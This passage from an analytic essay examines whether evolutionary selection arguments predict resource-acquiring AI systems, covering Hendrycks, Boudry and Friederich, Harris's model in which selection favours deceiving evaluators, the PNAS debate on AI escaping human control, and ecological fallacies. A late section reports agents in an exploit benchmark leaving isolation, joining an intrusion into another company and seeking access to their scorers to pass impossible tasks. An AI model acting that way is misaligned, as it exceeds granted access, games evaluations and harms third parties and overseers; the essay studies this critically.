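These are claims about fitness. If they are right, and copies keep the traits reliably enough, the shares of such agents should rise. The claims do not depend on what the agents want. The company in the shutdown example may have connected the second agent to its payroll for convenience, without the agent trying to become indispensable. Hendrycks also suggests that an AI system could argue to its operators that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable. This is a claim about one agent's strategy, and the difference in survival rates does not establish it.

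Hendrycks makes the same shift with the word "selfish". He defines it by behaviour, but writes in his introduction that selfish agents "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". In one of his scenarios, power-seeking agents "purposefully manipulate" their overseers into giving them more freedom. The definition doesn't support either statement. A capable agent may well acquire resources because it plans to, in which case its behaviour does reflect its motive, but one would have to study the agent to learn this. Elsewhere he is more careful, and says that the problem becomes especially hazardous *if* AI systems intend to act selfishly.

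His premises are conditional too. He writes that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development" and allows that unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could prevent the competition that drives it.

### Who decides what gets copied

The sign of the selection term depends on who or what sets fitness. Suppose an acquirer finishes 11 jobs in the time a light user takes to finish 10, but uses 30% more compute. If customers choose agents by jobs finished per hour, acquirers have a fitness of 1.1 and their share rises to 10.9%, as before. If customers choose by jobs finished per dollar of compute, acquirers have a fitness of $1.1/1.3$, or about 0.85, and their share falls to 8.6%, even though the agents behave the same way. The billing system could also decide the outcome, since a customer who pays a fixed price per job has no reason to care how much compute it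 uses.

Boudry and Friederich make this point against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from mating. They say Hendrycks relies on a "semantic shift", because he uses a minimal definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that selection will occur, and then predicts the results of blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions are met, but think it is decisive for predicting traits.

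They call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction and feral when it has escaped that control. AI systems are domesticated by this test, because people decide which systems to develop and release. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself outside human control.

Boudry and Friederich themselves say that domestication does not make a system safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could have complete control over which AI systems are reproduced and keep only the most lethal. Similarly, an investment firm might deliberately keep the agents that gain the most access and influence for it. Selection would then favour agents that acquire resources because the firm wants such agents.

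Markets are a harder case because no single person sets the criteria for selection. Boudry and Friederich concede that competition between companies can have results that no company intended, but argue that even ruthless competition for customers differs from blind selection and need not produce selfish systems. Their argument seems right as a reply to anyone who infers selfishness from competition alone, but it leaves open whether buyers can see the behaviour they would want to select against.

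An intelligent system might also work out how people select it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent could subvert its domestication this way, but reply that the objection risks being circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. This reply works against a claim about where selfishness first comes from, but is weaker against a claim about what survives, since every selection argument assumes some initial variation. In the example above, acquirers made up 10% of the population before selection began. Boudry and Friederich's second reply does not depend on circularity. They argue that for selfishness to build up gradually, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without provoking an effective response from designers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

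### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich therefore use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 idea of Darwinian spaces, which places evolving populations along several dimensions. Among them are how faithfully members copy their traits, whether small changes in design have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on a member's own characteristics rather than on luck. A population of animals with many small random mutations and a smooth relation between design and fitness is a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. An expanding empire is a marginal case because it can outgrow its rivals without clearly reproducing.

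Boudry and Friederich think AI development may be a marginal case in several respects. Designers can replace an entire architecture at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Designers also have some understanding of which changes will help. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a system can inherit traits from systems outside its line of descent.

This borrowing makes it harder to say how much of a change is due to selection. Suppose an acquirer sells well and a rival company makes its next product reserve spare servers too. The change shows up in the selection term if we count the new product as a successor of the acquirer it imitates, as Hendrycks would, but in the copying term if we count it as a successor of the rival's own previous product, which was a light user. The total is the same either way. A claim that selection caused the spread therefore means little without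 a definition of "successor".

### Systems that design their successors

Harris studies a population in which AI systems design their own successors. With perfect copying, the Price equation implies that mean fitness never falls. If the trait $z$ is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which cannot be negative. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. The result fails once copying errors are large enough, as with the acquirers that lost the trait in 10% of their copies.

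In biology, copying errors are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris replaces them with directed redesign, in which each program proposes successors with certain probabilities. He arranges all possible programs in an infinite tree, so a population never returns to a program it has left behind. People control fitness by deciding how much compute each program's descendants get, but they do not control which successors a program proposes.

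A program's long-run success in this model depends on its *lineage exponent*. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the size of the line descending from one unit of program $n$ after $s$ rounds. The lineage exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

which is the line's average growth factor per round over an unlimited future, if the limit exists. For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but every later program in its line has a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and every later program in its line has a fitness of 2. A's line has 3 members after one round and stays at 3. B's line has 1, then 2, then 4 members, so it overtakes A's in the third round. The lineage exponents are 1 and 2. Someone who measured fitness only in the first round would have bet on A.

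Fitness does not have to rise in this model. In the simplest counterexample, each program proposes only one successor, so there is no selection between successors, and their fitness can decline towards zero. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI system to design worse successors, but notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be a step towards later success.

He then proves that mean fitness does converge to the highest reachable value $f^*$ if the fitness that the population can reach has an upper limit and a condition he calls *η-locking* holds. Under η-locking, every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies.

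To see why, consider the locked copies whose fitness is above a threshold slightly below $f^*$. They lose none of their successors to redesign, so their number grows by more than the threshold factor in every round. Programs with a fitness below the threshold grow more slowly by definition, and unlocked programs above it grow more slowly because they lose at least a fraction η of their successors to the locked group. Eventually the locked group makes up almost the entire population.

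A developer comes fairly close to meeting this condition if it keeps old models available and unchanged, but not if it retires them. The proof also depends on the limit on fitness. Without that limit, a large part of the population can keep falling to low fitness even while the average grows without bound.

Harris applies the theorem to deception. He assumes that fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators, and that programs pass on the two independently. Suppose capability can contribute at most 1.5 and deception at most 0.3. Mean fitness can approach the maximum of 1.8 only if both contributions approach their maximums, so under η-locking the population ends up both capable and deceptive. "Deception" here is just a feature that raises an evaluator's rating. Harris describes a program's choice of successors as a mechanistic property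 of the program and the computer, and thinks it unhelpful to attribute intentions to programs in this context.

The proof would work equally well for surplus compute. If holding more of it increased fitness in the same way, the population would end up holding as much as it could reach. If holding it reduced fitness, for example because evaluators penalized it, the population would converge on programs that held as little as possible. The same theorem covers both cases, so the prediction depends entirely on the evaluators.

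Harris tentatively suggests that people should use objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, to decide which programs reproduce. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, though programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the criteria. He calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate or respond to one another, and they cannot borrow from other lines. Boudry and Friederich regard such borrowing as a prominent feature of how AI develops.

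### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*, a paper on these risks, in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this distinction closely matches the one between domestic and feral populations.

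Müller and colleagues think that breeders could lose control. One of their reasons is that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape from it, as antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria. This reason appears in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

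Selection can favour acquirers that escape detection even as acquirers overall become rarer. In one example, a population has 9,000 light users, 900 acquirers whose surplus compute shows up in the logs, and 100 whose surplus compute does not. Without intervention, both kinds of acquirer would have a fitness of 1.1, compared with 1 for light users. An auditor removes 90% of the visible acquirers and 10% of the hidden ones in each round, which lowers their fitness to 0.11 and 0.99. After two rounds, about 11 visible and 98 hidden acquirers remain. Nine in ten acquirers are now hidden, up from one in ten, but acquirers' share of the population has fallen from 10% to 1.2%. For the hidden acquirers to spread, the auditor would have to miss more of them. If it caught only 5% in each round, their fitness would be 1.045 and their share would grow.

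The other reason is that people bred animals for traits that did not affect their control over the animals' reproduction, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape. This is a plausible difference from dogs and wheat, although its size depends on how closely ability and escape are correlated in practice. The institute's announcement reports that Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralized human control, and that this control has to be complete. It adds that harm does not require superior intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

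Boudry answered in a letter to the journal titled *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be a serious threat, but called the assessment of how close it is "overstated", a case he makes at greater length in his essay. The paper's examples from current AI development include methods that repeatedly vary and select prompts or whole models. Boudry counts these methods as domesticated evolution because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. He also objected to a passage about whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", because the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of wild selection, whereas AI systems have always been domesticated.

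In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle to argue that if the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, governments should act on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion without waiting for certainty. They then defend three points about evolution. Breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Deception, whether it evolves or emerges from training, gives AI systems leverage over people and could help them gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. And in recent experiments, AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting and made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues concede that this copying did not result from evolution, but say that it makes a transition to the ecosystem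 scenario possible. On Wuhan, they say they meant that people already knew before the pandemic the routes by which new animal diseases arise, and could have restricted them.

Continuing the exchange on his blog in *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and blames it for premature deaths from air pollution in countries that turned away from nuclear power. He doubts that anyone knew all the routes to new diseases before 2020. He also notes that until recently every animal breeder judged animals by their outward behaviour and appearance, without knowing about genes.

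Müller and colleagues are right that breeding may leave rare behavioural flaws in place. Suppose a system fails catastrophically in one task out of 10,000. A breeder who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, so the flaw hardly affects the system's fitness. But this does not show that breeding makes such flaws more common. For that, they would have to be linked to something the breeder wants, and the paper suggests they are linked to cognitive ability.

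Boudry also denies that language models really deceive anyone. In biology, deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, and he argues that a deployed model has no such stake because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This seems too strong, because if developers use customer ratings to decide which version of a model to build on, an answer that misleads customers into giving a high rating affects what gets copied. Harris's model covers this case without requiring the language model to have a stake or an intention. The objection does not affect Boudry's separate claim that such behaviour does not show that the system has selfish goals.

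The dispute is mainly about how secure human control over copying is. Both sides accept that selection could favour dangerous traits without this control, and Boudry supports the proposal to ban releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Evidence that a system can copy itself is relevant, but an ecosystem scenario also requires that the copies persist, differ in heritable ways and spread at different rates. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) finds the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to regulate with. It calls for measurable thresholds that regulators could use to judge when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

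### From a shift in shares to a forecast

A selection argument can support the claim that, if light users never produce acquirers, the acquirers' share rises in every round in which their fitness, multiplied by the fraction of their copies that keep the trait, exceeds the population's mean fitness. In the example, the initial mean is 1.01, so the share rises in the first round if 95% of copies keep the trait ($1.1 \times 0.95 = 1.045$) but not if 90% do ($1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$). This claim requires no theory of what the systems want. Whether it helps with a decision depends on information that the argument does not provide.

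How fast acquirers spread depends on the size of their fitness advantage. With a fitness of 1.1, they went from 10% to half of the population in about 23 rounds. With a fitness of 1.01, they would need about 221. If developers replace their systems every three months, 23 rounds take about six years and 221 take about 55. Showing only that acquirers have *some* advantage is therefore not enough to predict how quickly they would spread. Researchers could estimate the advantage by tracking which agents customers keep in a simulated market, or from records of which deployed systems companies renew.

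It also matters whether the trait already exists. Boudry thinks that evolution in the wild could produce unified systems with drives of their own and an instinct for self-preservation, but he is describing something new that develops gradually over millions of rounds. The 23 rounds in the example are for a trait that a tenth of the population already has. A forecast that takes its speed from the example and its outcome from Boudry's scenario would therefore have no basis.

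A group's share can also rise while its total shrinks, because shares depend only on the ratio between fitness values. Suppose 1,000 systems include 100 acquirers with ten surplus servers each. If companies cut back and the fitness values are 0.55 and 0.50 instead of 1.1 and 1.0, the share of acquirers still rises to 10.9%, but only 55 acquirers remain and their surplus falls from 1,000 servers to 550. The announcement of the paper by Müller and colleagues contains a prediction about totals, namely that an efficiently self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. Supporting it would require showing that the number of systems, or the amount each one uses, will keep growing. Conversely, Harris notes that when a single system could do enormous damage, expected harm can remain unlimited even if the share of dangerous programs shrinks towards zero.

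Selection also cannot separate agents that behave the same way for different reasons. Suppose two kinds of agent each keep ten spare servers, one because it aims to have them and the other out of a habit that training never penalized. If they behave alike wherever people evaluate them, they have the same fitness, and selection leaves the ratio of one kind to the other unchanged. The difference would matter if someone tried to take the servers back, because only the first kind has a goal that this would frustrate. To find out which kind they have, developers would need to examine the agents' internals or test them in situations where the two kinds behave differently.

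## Moving from a population figure to a claim about one system

A successful selection argument gives the share of a population that will have some trait, for example that acquirers will make up half of all deployed assistants after 23 rounds of copying. People who run a single assistant want to know what that assistant will do. The share supports some conclusions about it, but fewer than people tend to draw. Social scientists have long known that inferences from a group to one of its members can go badly wrong.

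### Birthplace and illiteracy in 1930

The standard example comes from *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), in which the sociologist Robinson used the 1930 US census to compare foreign birth with illiteracy among the 97 million people aged ten and over. Across individuals, the correlation between the two was 0.118, where 0 means no linear association and 1 a perfect one. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the US.

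Robinson then correlated each state's percentage of foreign-born people with its percentage of illiterate people and got −0.526. When he grouped the states into nine large divisions, the correlation was −0.619. Someone who had only the state percentages would probably have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than natives. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data and that the correct figure is −0.46, so the reversal remains.

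Immigrants mostly settled where illiteracy was low. By Robinson's counts, the illiteracy rate was 2.7% in the four regions where most immigrants lived (New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central states and the Pacific states) and 5.8% in the rest of the country. States with many immigrants therefore had low illiteracy rates, even though immigrants were illiterate more often than natives.

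The same thing can happen with AI systems. Two companies, North and South, each run 100 systems, and South gives its systems a much looser budget.

| Company | Systems running model A | Acquirers among them | Systems running other models | Acquirers among them | Acquirers in the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 1 (5%) | 17% |
| South | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 20 (25%) | 32% |
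| Both | 100 | 28 (28%) | 100 | 21 (21%) | 24.5% |

The company that uses more of model A has fewer acquirers, but in both companies and overall, model A acquires more often than the other models. South's budget raises the acquisition rate for every model, and South happens to use little of model A.

Robinson gives an equation that connects the correlation across groups with the correlations across and within them. It is easier to follow in terms of covariance, which also appears in the Price equation:

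$$\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{all systems}} = \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{within companies}} + \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{between companies}}.$$

The first term on the right is the average covariance within a company, and the second is the covariance of the company averages. If one variable is 1 for systems that run model A, the other is 1 for acquirers, and each is 0 otherwise, the example gives $0.0175 = 0.0400 - 0.0225$. Someone with just the company percentages can calculate only the −0.0225.

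Correlations across groups and across individuals can differ in size even when they have the same sign. Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 between being Black and being illiterate across individuals, at a time when many states gave Black children separate and worse schools. The correlation was 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions. The size of a group correlation thus depends partly on the choice of group boundaries.

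Robinson did not use the term "ecological fallacy". Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes Hubert and Wainer, who credit the name to Selvin in 1958 and note that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had described the error in 1939. The group figures themselves are sound, and the fallacy lies in the inference drawn from them. For example, a regulator who can inspect only one of the two companies and wants to find as many acquirers as possible should use the company percentages and choose South.

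### Picking one system at random

Some inferences from a population to one of its members are valid. If 200 of 1,000 deployed systems are acquirers and someone picks one at random, the chance of picking an acquirer is 20%, regardless of why the systems acquire resources.

Applying a population figure to one system requires that the system be drawn at random from the population. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are acquirers with three servers each, and the other 800 are light users with one server each. An inspector who picks a random server and looks up which system holds it will find an acquirer in 600 cases out of 1,400, or 43%, although only 20% of the systems are acquirers. A system that its operator notices because its cloud bill has doubled isn't a random draw either.

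The 20% figure also applies only until someone learns more about the system. An audit that flags 90% of acquirers and 10% of light users would flag 180 acquirers and 80 light users. A flagged system would then have a 69% chance of being an acquirer, and an unflagged one just under 3%. The three percentages differ because they rest on different information, not because the system has changed.

Predicting what one system will do is harder when it belongs to several groups with different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. If 50% of the systems running model A acquire resources, but only 5% of the systems in hospitals do, neither figure is right for a hospital's copy of model A. Someone could count the hospital copies of model A separately, but if there are only four, the count will be weak evidence.

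### What the totals still rule out

Often nobody has published the rate for the group that matters. A cloud provider might report that 30% of its systems run model A and that 20% of all its systems acquire resources, without reporting how many model A systems acquire resources. Robinson traced the ecological fallacy to this missing information, since the row and column totals of a two-by-two table do not determine its cell values. In *An Alternative to Ecological Correlation*, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis (1953) worked out how far the totals limit the possible cell values.

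Let $a$ be the share of systems that run model A, and $q$ the share that acquire. The share that do both cannot be larger than either $a$ or $q$. If $a$ and $q$ add up to more than 1, some systems must do both, and their share is at least $a + q - 1$. Dividing by $a$ gives the limits on $r_A$, the rate of acquisition within model A:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{a+q-1}{a}\right) \le r_A \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{q}{a}\right).$$

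With $a = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$, the rate within A lies anywhere from 0 to 67%. We learn little from this range, but it rules out the claim that every copy of A acquires resources. In a cluster of servers where 90% of systems run A and 80% of systems acquire resources, the rate within A lies between 78% and 89%. The rate for the other models in that cluster could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because they make up only a tenth of the systems.

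Breaking a population into clusters can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose the provider for which 30% of systems run A and 20% acquire resources has 1,000 systems in two clusters. The first has 250 systems, of which 225 run A and 200 acquire resources, the same percentages as in the second example. The second has 750 systems, of which 75 run A and none acquire resources. Between 175 and 200 copies of A must then acquire resources, so the rate among all 300 copies is between 58% and 67%. The rate could be anywhere from 0 to 67% if we knew only the provider's overall totals.

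From the national totals alone, the method shows only that the illiteracy rate of foreign-born people in Robinson's data was between 0 and about 30%. The true rate was 9.9%. The midpoint of such a range is not an estimate, because the totals give no reason to prefer it to any other value.

An analyst could get a single number by assuming that model A acquires at one rate everywhere and the other models at another. For North and South this gives two equations:

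$$0.8\,r_A + 0.2\,r_B = 0.17, \qquad 0.2\,r_A + 0.8\,r_B = 0.32,$$

where $r_B$ is the rate for the other models. The solution is 12% for model A and 37% for the rest. The true figures are 28% and 21%, so the assumption makes the worse model look like the better one. It fails because South's loose budget raises both rates. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, takes the basic message of Robinson's paper to be that group data can estimate individual associations only in very rare situations. Equal rates in every group would be one of these, but the group totals alone usually cannot confirm that the rates are equal.

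### Always fighting, or fighting 40% of the time

Even an exact rate for a group does not show how the behaviour is spread among its members. The Hawk–Dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith developed from his work with George Price in the 1970s, illustrates this. Two animals meet over a prize worth 4. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to any hawk. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury that costs 10, so each gets −3 on average. Two doves get an average of 2 each.

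| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

The animals could be replaced by two AI agents that want the same block of compute, with hawks cancelling each other's jobs until one of them loses its work. If opponents play hawk in a fraction $p$ of encounters, playing hawk earns $-3p + 4(1-p)$ on average, and playing dove earns $2(1-p)$. The two payoffs are equal when $p = 0.4$. Hawks do better when $p$ is below 40%, and doves do better when it is above. If more successful strategies are copied more, selection therefore pushes the rate of aggression towards 40%.

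Two different populations can have this rate. In one, 40% of the systems always play hawk and 60% always play dove. In the other, every system has a 40% chance of playing hawk at each encounter, regardless of its earlier choices. Observers who see each system only once cannot tell the two populations apart. If they watch one randomly chosen system twice, the chance that it plays hawk both times is 40% in the first population and $0.4 \times 0.4$, or 16%, in the second.

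Mixtures of the two fall in between. If each system has its own fixed probability $p_i$ of playing hawk, and its choices are otherwise independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{hawk twice}) = \bar p^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(p_i),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The variance is 0.24 in the first population and 0 in the second. In a third, where a fifth of the systems always play hawk and the rest do so a quarter of the time, the overall rate is again 40%, but the chance of seeing hawk twice is 25%. Repeated observation of the same systems therefore provides information that no survey of single encounters can, however large the survey.

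If an operator removed every system that had played hawk, aggression would end in the first population, at least until a new hawk arrived and did well among so many doves. In the second population, the remaining systems would be just as aggressive as the ones removed. A fleet of copies of one model, which differ only by chance and circumstance, may well be more like the second population.

### Sober and Neander on selection and individuals

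In the Hawk–Dove game, selection explains why 40% of encounters involve aggression. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection can also explain why a particular individual has the traits it has. Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that it cannot. He compared selection to a school that admits children to a class only if they already read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why all the children in the class read that well, but the explanation for why any one of them can read is how that child learned.

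The best argument for Sober's view is to consider what would have happened without selection. If customers had never preferred acquirers, there would be more light users on the market, but a given acquirer, copied from the same parent in the same way, would have had the same habits. So selection changed which other systems existed alongside that acquirer, rather than its own habits.

Karen Neander replied, in papers of 1988 and 1995, that this overlooks cumulative selection. Complex traits usually need several changes that build on one another, and selection affects the chance that later changes will occur in individuals that already have the earlier ones. Suppose hoarding servers takes two changes, and each occurs in one new copy in 1,000. If the first change stays rare, at one system in 1,000, only about one new copy in a million will have both. If selection first spreads it to half the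 population, about one new copy in 2,000 will have both, or 500 times as many. In that case, selection helps explain why the trait arose at all, and therefore why particular individuals have it.

Sober answered in 1995 that cumulative selection still explains facts about the population, such as why it came to include systems with both changes. A given system with both changes got the first from its parent and the second from a copying error. Once we take the parent as given, the earlier success of other systems doesn't help explain why this system has both changes. Neander's side can object to taking the parent as given, because without the earlier selection there would probably have been no parent with the first change.

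Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the same individual. This matters in practice for AI systems because "our assistant" can mean either a particular trained model or whatever model currently does the job. If customers' preference for models that acquire resources led a company to buy one when it would otherwise have bought a model that uses few, selection explains why the company's assistant acquires resources. It does not follow that selection explains why that trained model does, and Sober's argument seems right about the trained model if the trait arose in one step.

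Training differs from selection between systems because it changes an individual network. When developers reward a network for finishing jobs and its weights shift towards hoarding servers, that network has changed, as a child does when learning to read. "It acquires because training rewarded hoarding" therefore explains the individual network, and both Sober and Neander could accept it. "It acquires because acquirers were selected" needs more support. Sober holds that this second explanation is true only of the population, while Neander holds that it can be true of the system, but only if repeated rounds of selection and modification built the trait up. Neander's argument does not apply if hoarding appeared complete in one training run and customers then bought many copies.

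Under both views, selection for acquirers makes a randomly chosen system more likely to be an acquirer, whether or not the selection explains that system's behaviour. Under both views, too, ending the selection would not change a system already running. To change that system, its operator would have to retrain, restrict or replace it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can attack software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found and used a shared message board, and about 700 of these joined an intrusion into Hugging Face. Joining counts as resource acquisition because the agents gained access to another company's systems when their tasks did not call for it.

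The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI published its own account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on the same day.

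The fraction that joined depends on which agents one counts.

| Collection of agents | Fraction that joined |
|---|---|
| All agents launched (tens of thousands) | Under 7%, even if there were only 10,000 |
| Agents that used the message board (about 1,200) | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and active during it (533) | Over 90% |

Each figure is the correct probability for an agent drawn at random from that collection. The 533 agents in the last row include at least 480 of the participants, so at most about 220 of the other 670 or so agents took part. Agents that were on the board as the attack gathered pace were therefore much more likely to take part, and the 58% is an average over agents in very different positions. METR cautions that some of the agents it counted may have taken part only briefly.

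METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI says it trained the internal model to advance capabilities such as persistence and collaboration between agents, and that it did not intend to release the model.

Duncan and Davis's method uses the totals alone to set limits on each model's rate of joining. A search for agents that had interacted with the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If 700 of these agents joined, the internal model's rate must be between 54% and 65%, while Sol's could be anything from 0 to 100%. Adding METR's estimate of the mix of models among the attackers gives rates of about 62% for the internal model and 29% for Sol. These figures are rough, and the gap alone does not show that Sol was less inclined to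 join, since its agents may have had different tasks or used the board at different times.

To study why agents joined, METR also had AI agents label the reasons that 100 participants gave in their written reasoning during the busiest hour for joining. A participant could have several reasons. Ninety-seven wanted access to the program that would score their work, or information about it. Eighty-nine were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR did not have time to check them in detail.

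Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they wanted to find another way to pass. This fits the argument about single agents fairly well, since agents with a narrow goal sought access they thought might help them achieve it. It gives little reason to think they valued the access for its own sake. OpenAI's technical report describes the actions as a by-product of trying to solve the tests, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The two descriptions are compatible, because the agents sought a passing score by means their instructions ruled out.

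The group also influenced the agents' reasoning. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another judged the activity malicious and did not take part. METR found that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended, but that ethical concerns rarely limited what they did.

None of this gives the chance that a particular agent would join if it faced the same situation again. Each agent went through the incident only once, so the 58% is ambiguous in the same way as the 40% in the Hawk–Dove game. Every agent might have had a moderate chance of joining, or circumstances might have made joining almost certain for some and impossible for others. The figure of over 90% for agents already on the board favours the second reading. A direct test would be to restart the same model many times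 from the same point, with the same messages in view, and count how often it joined. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it. The agents also shared a model and read one another's messages, so their 700 decisions are not independent evidence.

The attack spread during those days because running agents read messages and changed what they were doing. Selection between systems does not explain the spread, since nobody was making extra copies of the agents that joined. Training may have contributed. OpenAI reports that the internal model's training overlapped with a period in which agents had an unintended message board and internet access. If training rewarded agents for using them, that would help explain the model's behaviour directly, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

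The fractions apply even less directly to a customer's assistant that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, because that assistant was never in the collection from which the 1,200 came. OpenAI points out that the agents in the incident ran without the safeguards and system prompts OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI has an interest in stressing this difference, but METR, which did not investigate the question, also thinks the missing cyber safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. To estimate how often the assistant would take access it does not need, the operator would have to test it with the assistant's own tools and instructions, including in situations where other agents are already breaking the rules.

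## Moving from a claim about single systems to a claim about a population

An operator who runs such tests learns how often one assistant takes access it does not need. That result alone does not support a claim about AI systems in general. Although a population consists only of its members, something can be true of every member and false of the whole, and assuming otherwise is the fallacy of composition. For example, any one person in a football stadium can see better by standing up, but hardly anybody sees better if everybody stands.

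Some properties of single systems carry over to a population. If each of 100 assistants holds two surplus servers, together they hold 200. This inference works because the premise describes all 100 assistants at the same moment. The claim "each assistant would get two more servers if it asked" describes one assistant asking while the others stay as they are, so it doesn't establish what happens when all 100 ask.

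### The atomistic fallacy

Statisticians call one version of this mistake the atomistic fallacy. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* explains that it occurs when investigators find an association between two variables among individuals and wrongly infer a relationship among groups or organizations. This is the reverse of the error Robinson described.

The example of North and South shows this error too. Across both companies, 28% of systems running model A were acquirers, compared with 21% of the rest. Model A made up 80% of North's systems and 20% of South's, so someone using only these figures would predict 26.6% acquirers in North and 22.4% in South. The true figures were 17% and 32%. The prediction puts the companies in the wrong order because it leaves out South's loose budget.

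Diez-Roux (2000), in *Multilevel Analysis in Public Health Research*, distinguishes the effects of a group's composition, meaning the characteristics of its members, from the effects of its context, meaning characteristics of the group itself, such as its budget. Some contextual variables have no counterpart in a single member. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* gives the example of whether a person lives in a democracy, and adds that the risk of catching a sexually transmitted infection depends on how common the infection is as well as on the person's own behaviour. Whether a cloud provider rations compute is a similar fact about AI systems' surroundings, so testing one agent with unlimited servers in a laboratory will not show how it behaves under rationing.

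### From possible goals to released systems

The power-seeking theorems count possible goals, or possible settings of a training process. To get from there to a share of deployed systems, one has to know how common each goal is among them:

$$\text{share of acquirers} = \sum_g d_g\,a_g.$$

Here $d_g$ is the fraction of deployed systems that have goal $g$, and $a_g$ is the chance that a system with that goal acquires resources. A theorem can give information about $a_g$ if the systems act optimally or nearly so. Developers and customers determine $d_g$, and their choices can mean that most deployed systems don't acquire resources even if most possible goals would lead a system to do so, or the reverse.

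Turner and colleagues say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking "in the absence of prior information". Someone who doesn't know which of six goals a developer chose might reasonably give each a probability of 1/6, but these probabilities describe that person's ignorance, and the developer may have given all its systems the same goal. Even if training drew evenly from the goals that fit its data, as *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* assumes, someone would then decide which trained systems to release, and that decision could change the mix of goals.

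A developer's choice of which systems to release can substantially change the share that acquire resources. Suppose 300 training runs produce 200 acquirers and 100 light users of resources, and the developer's release test blocks 80% of the acquirers and 5% of the light users. The developer releases 40 acquirers and 95 light users, so acquirers fall from 67% of trained systems to 30% of released ones. A developer who released the systems that finished the most jobs might instead raise the share of acquirers.

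### When every system acquires

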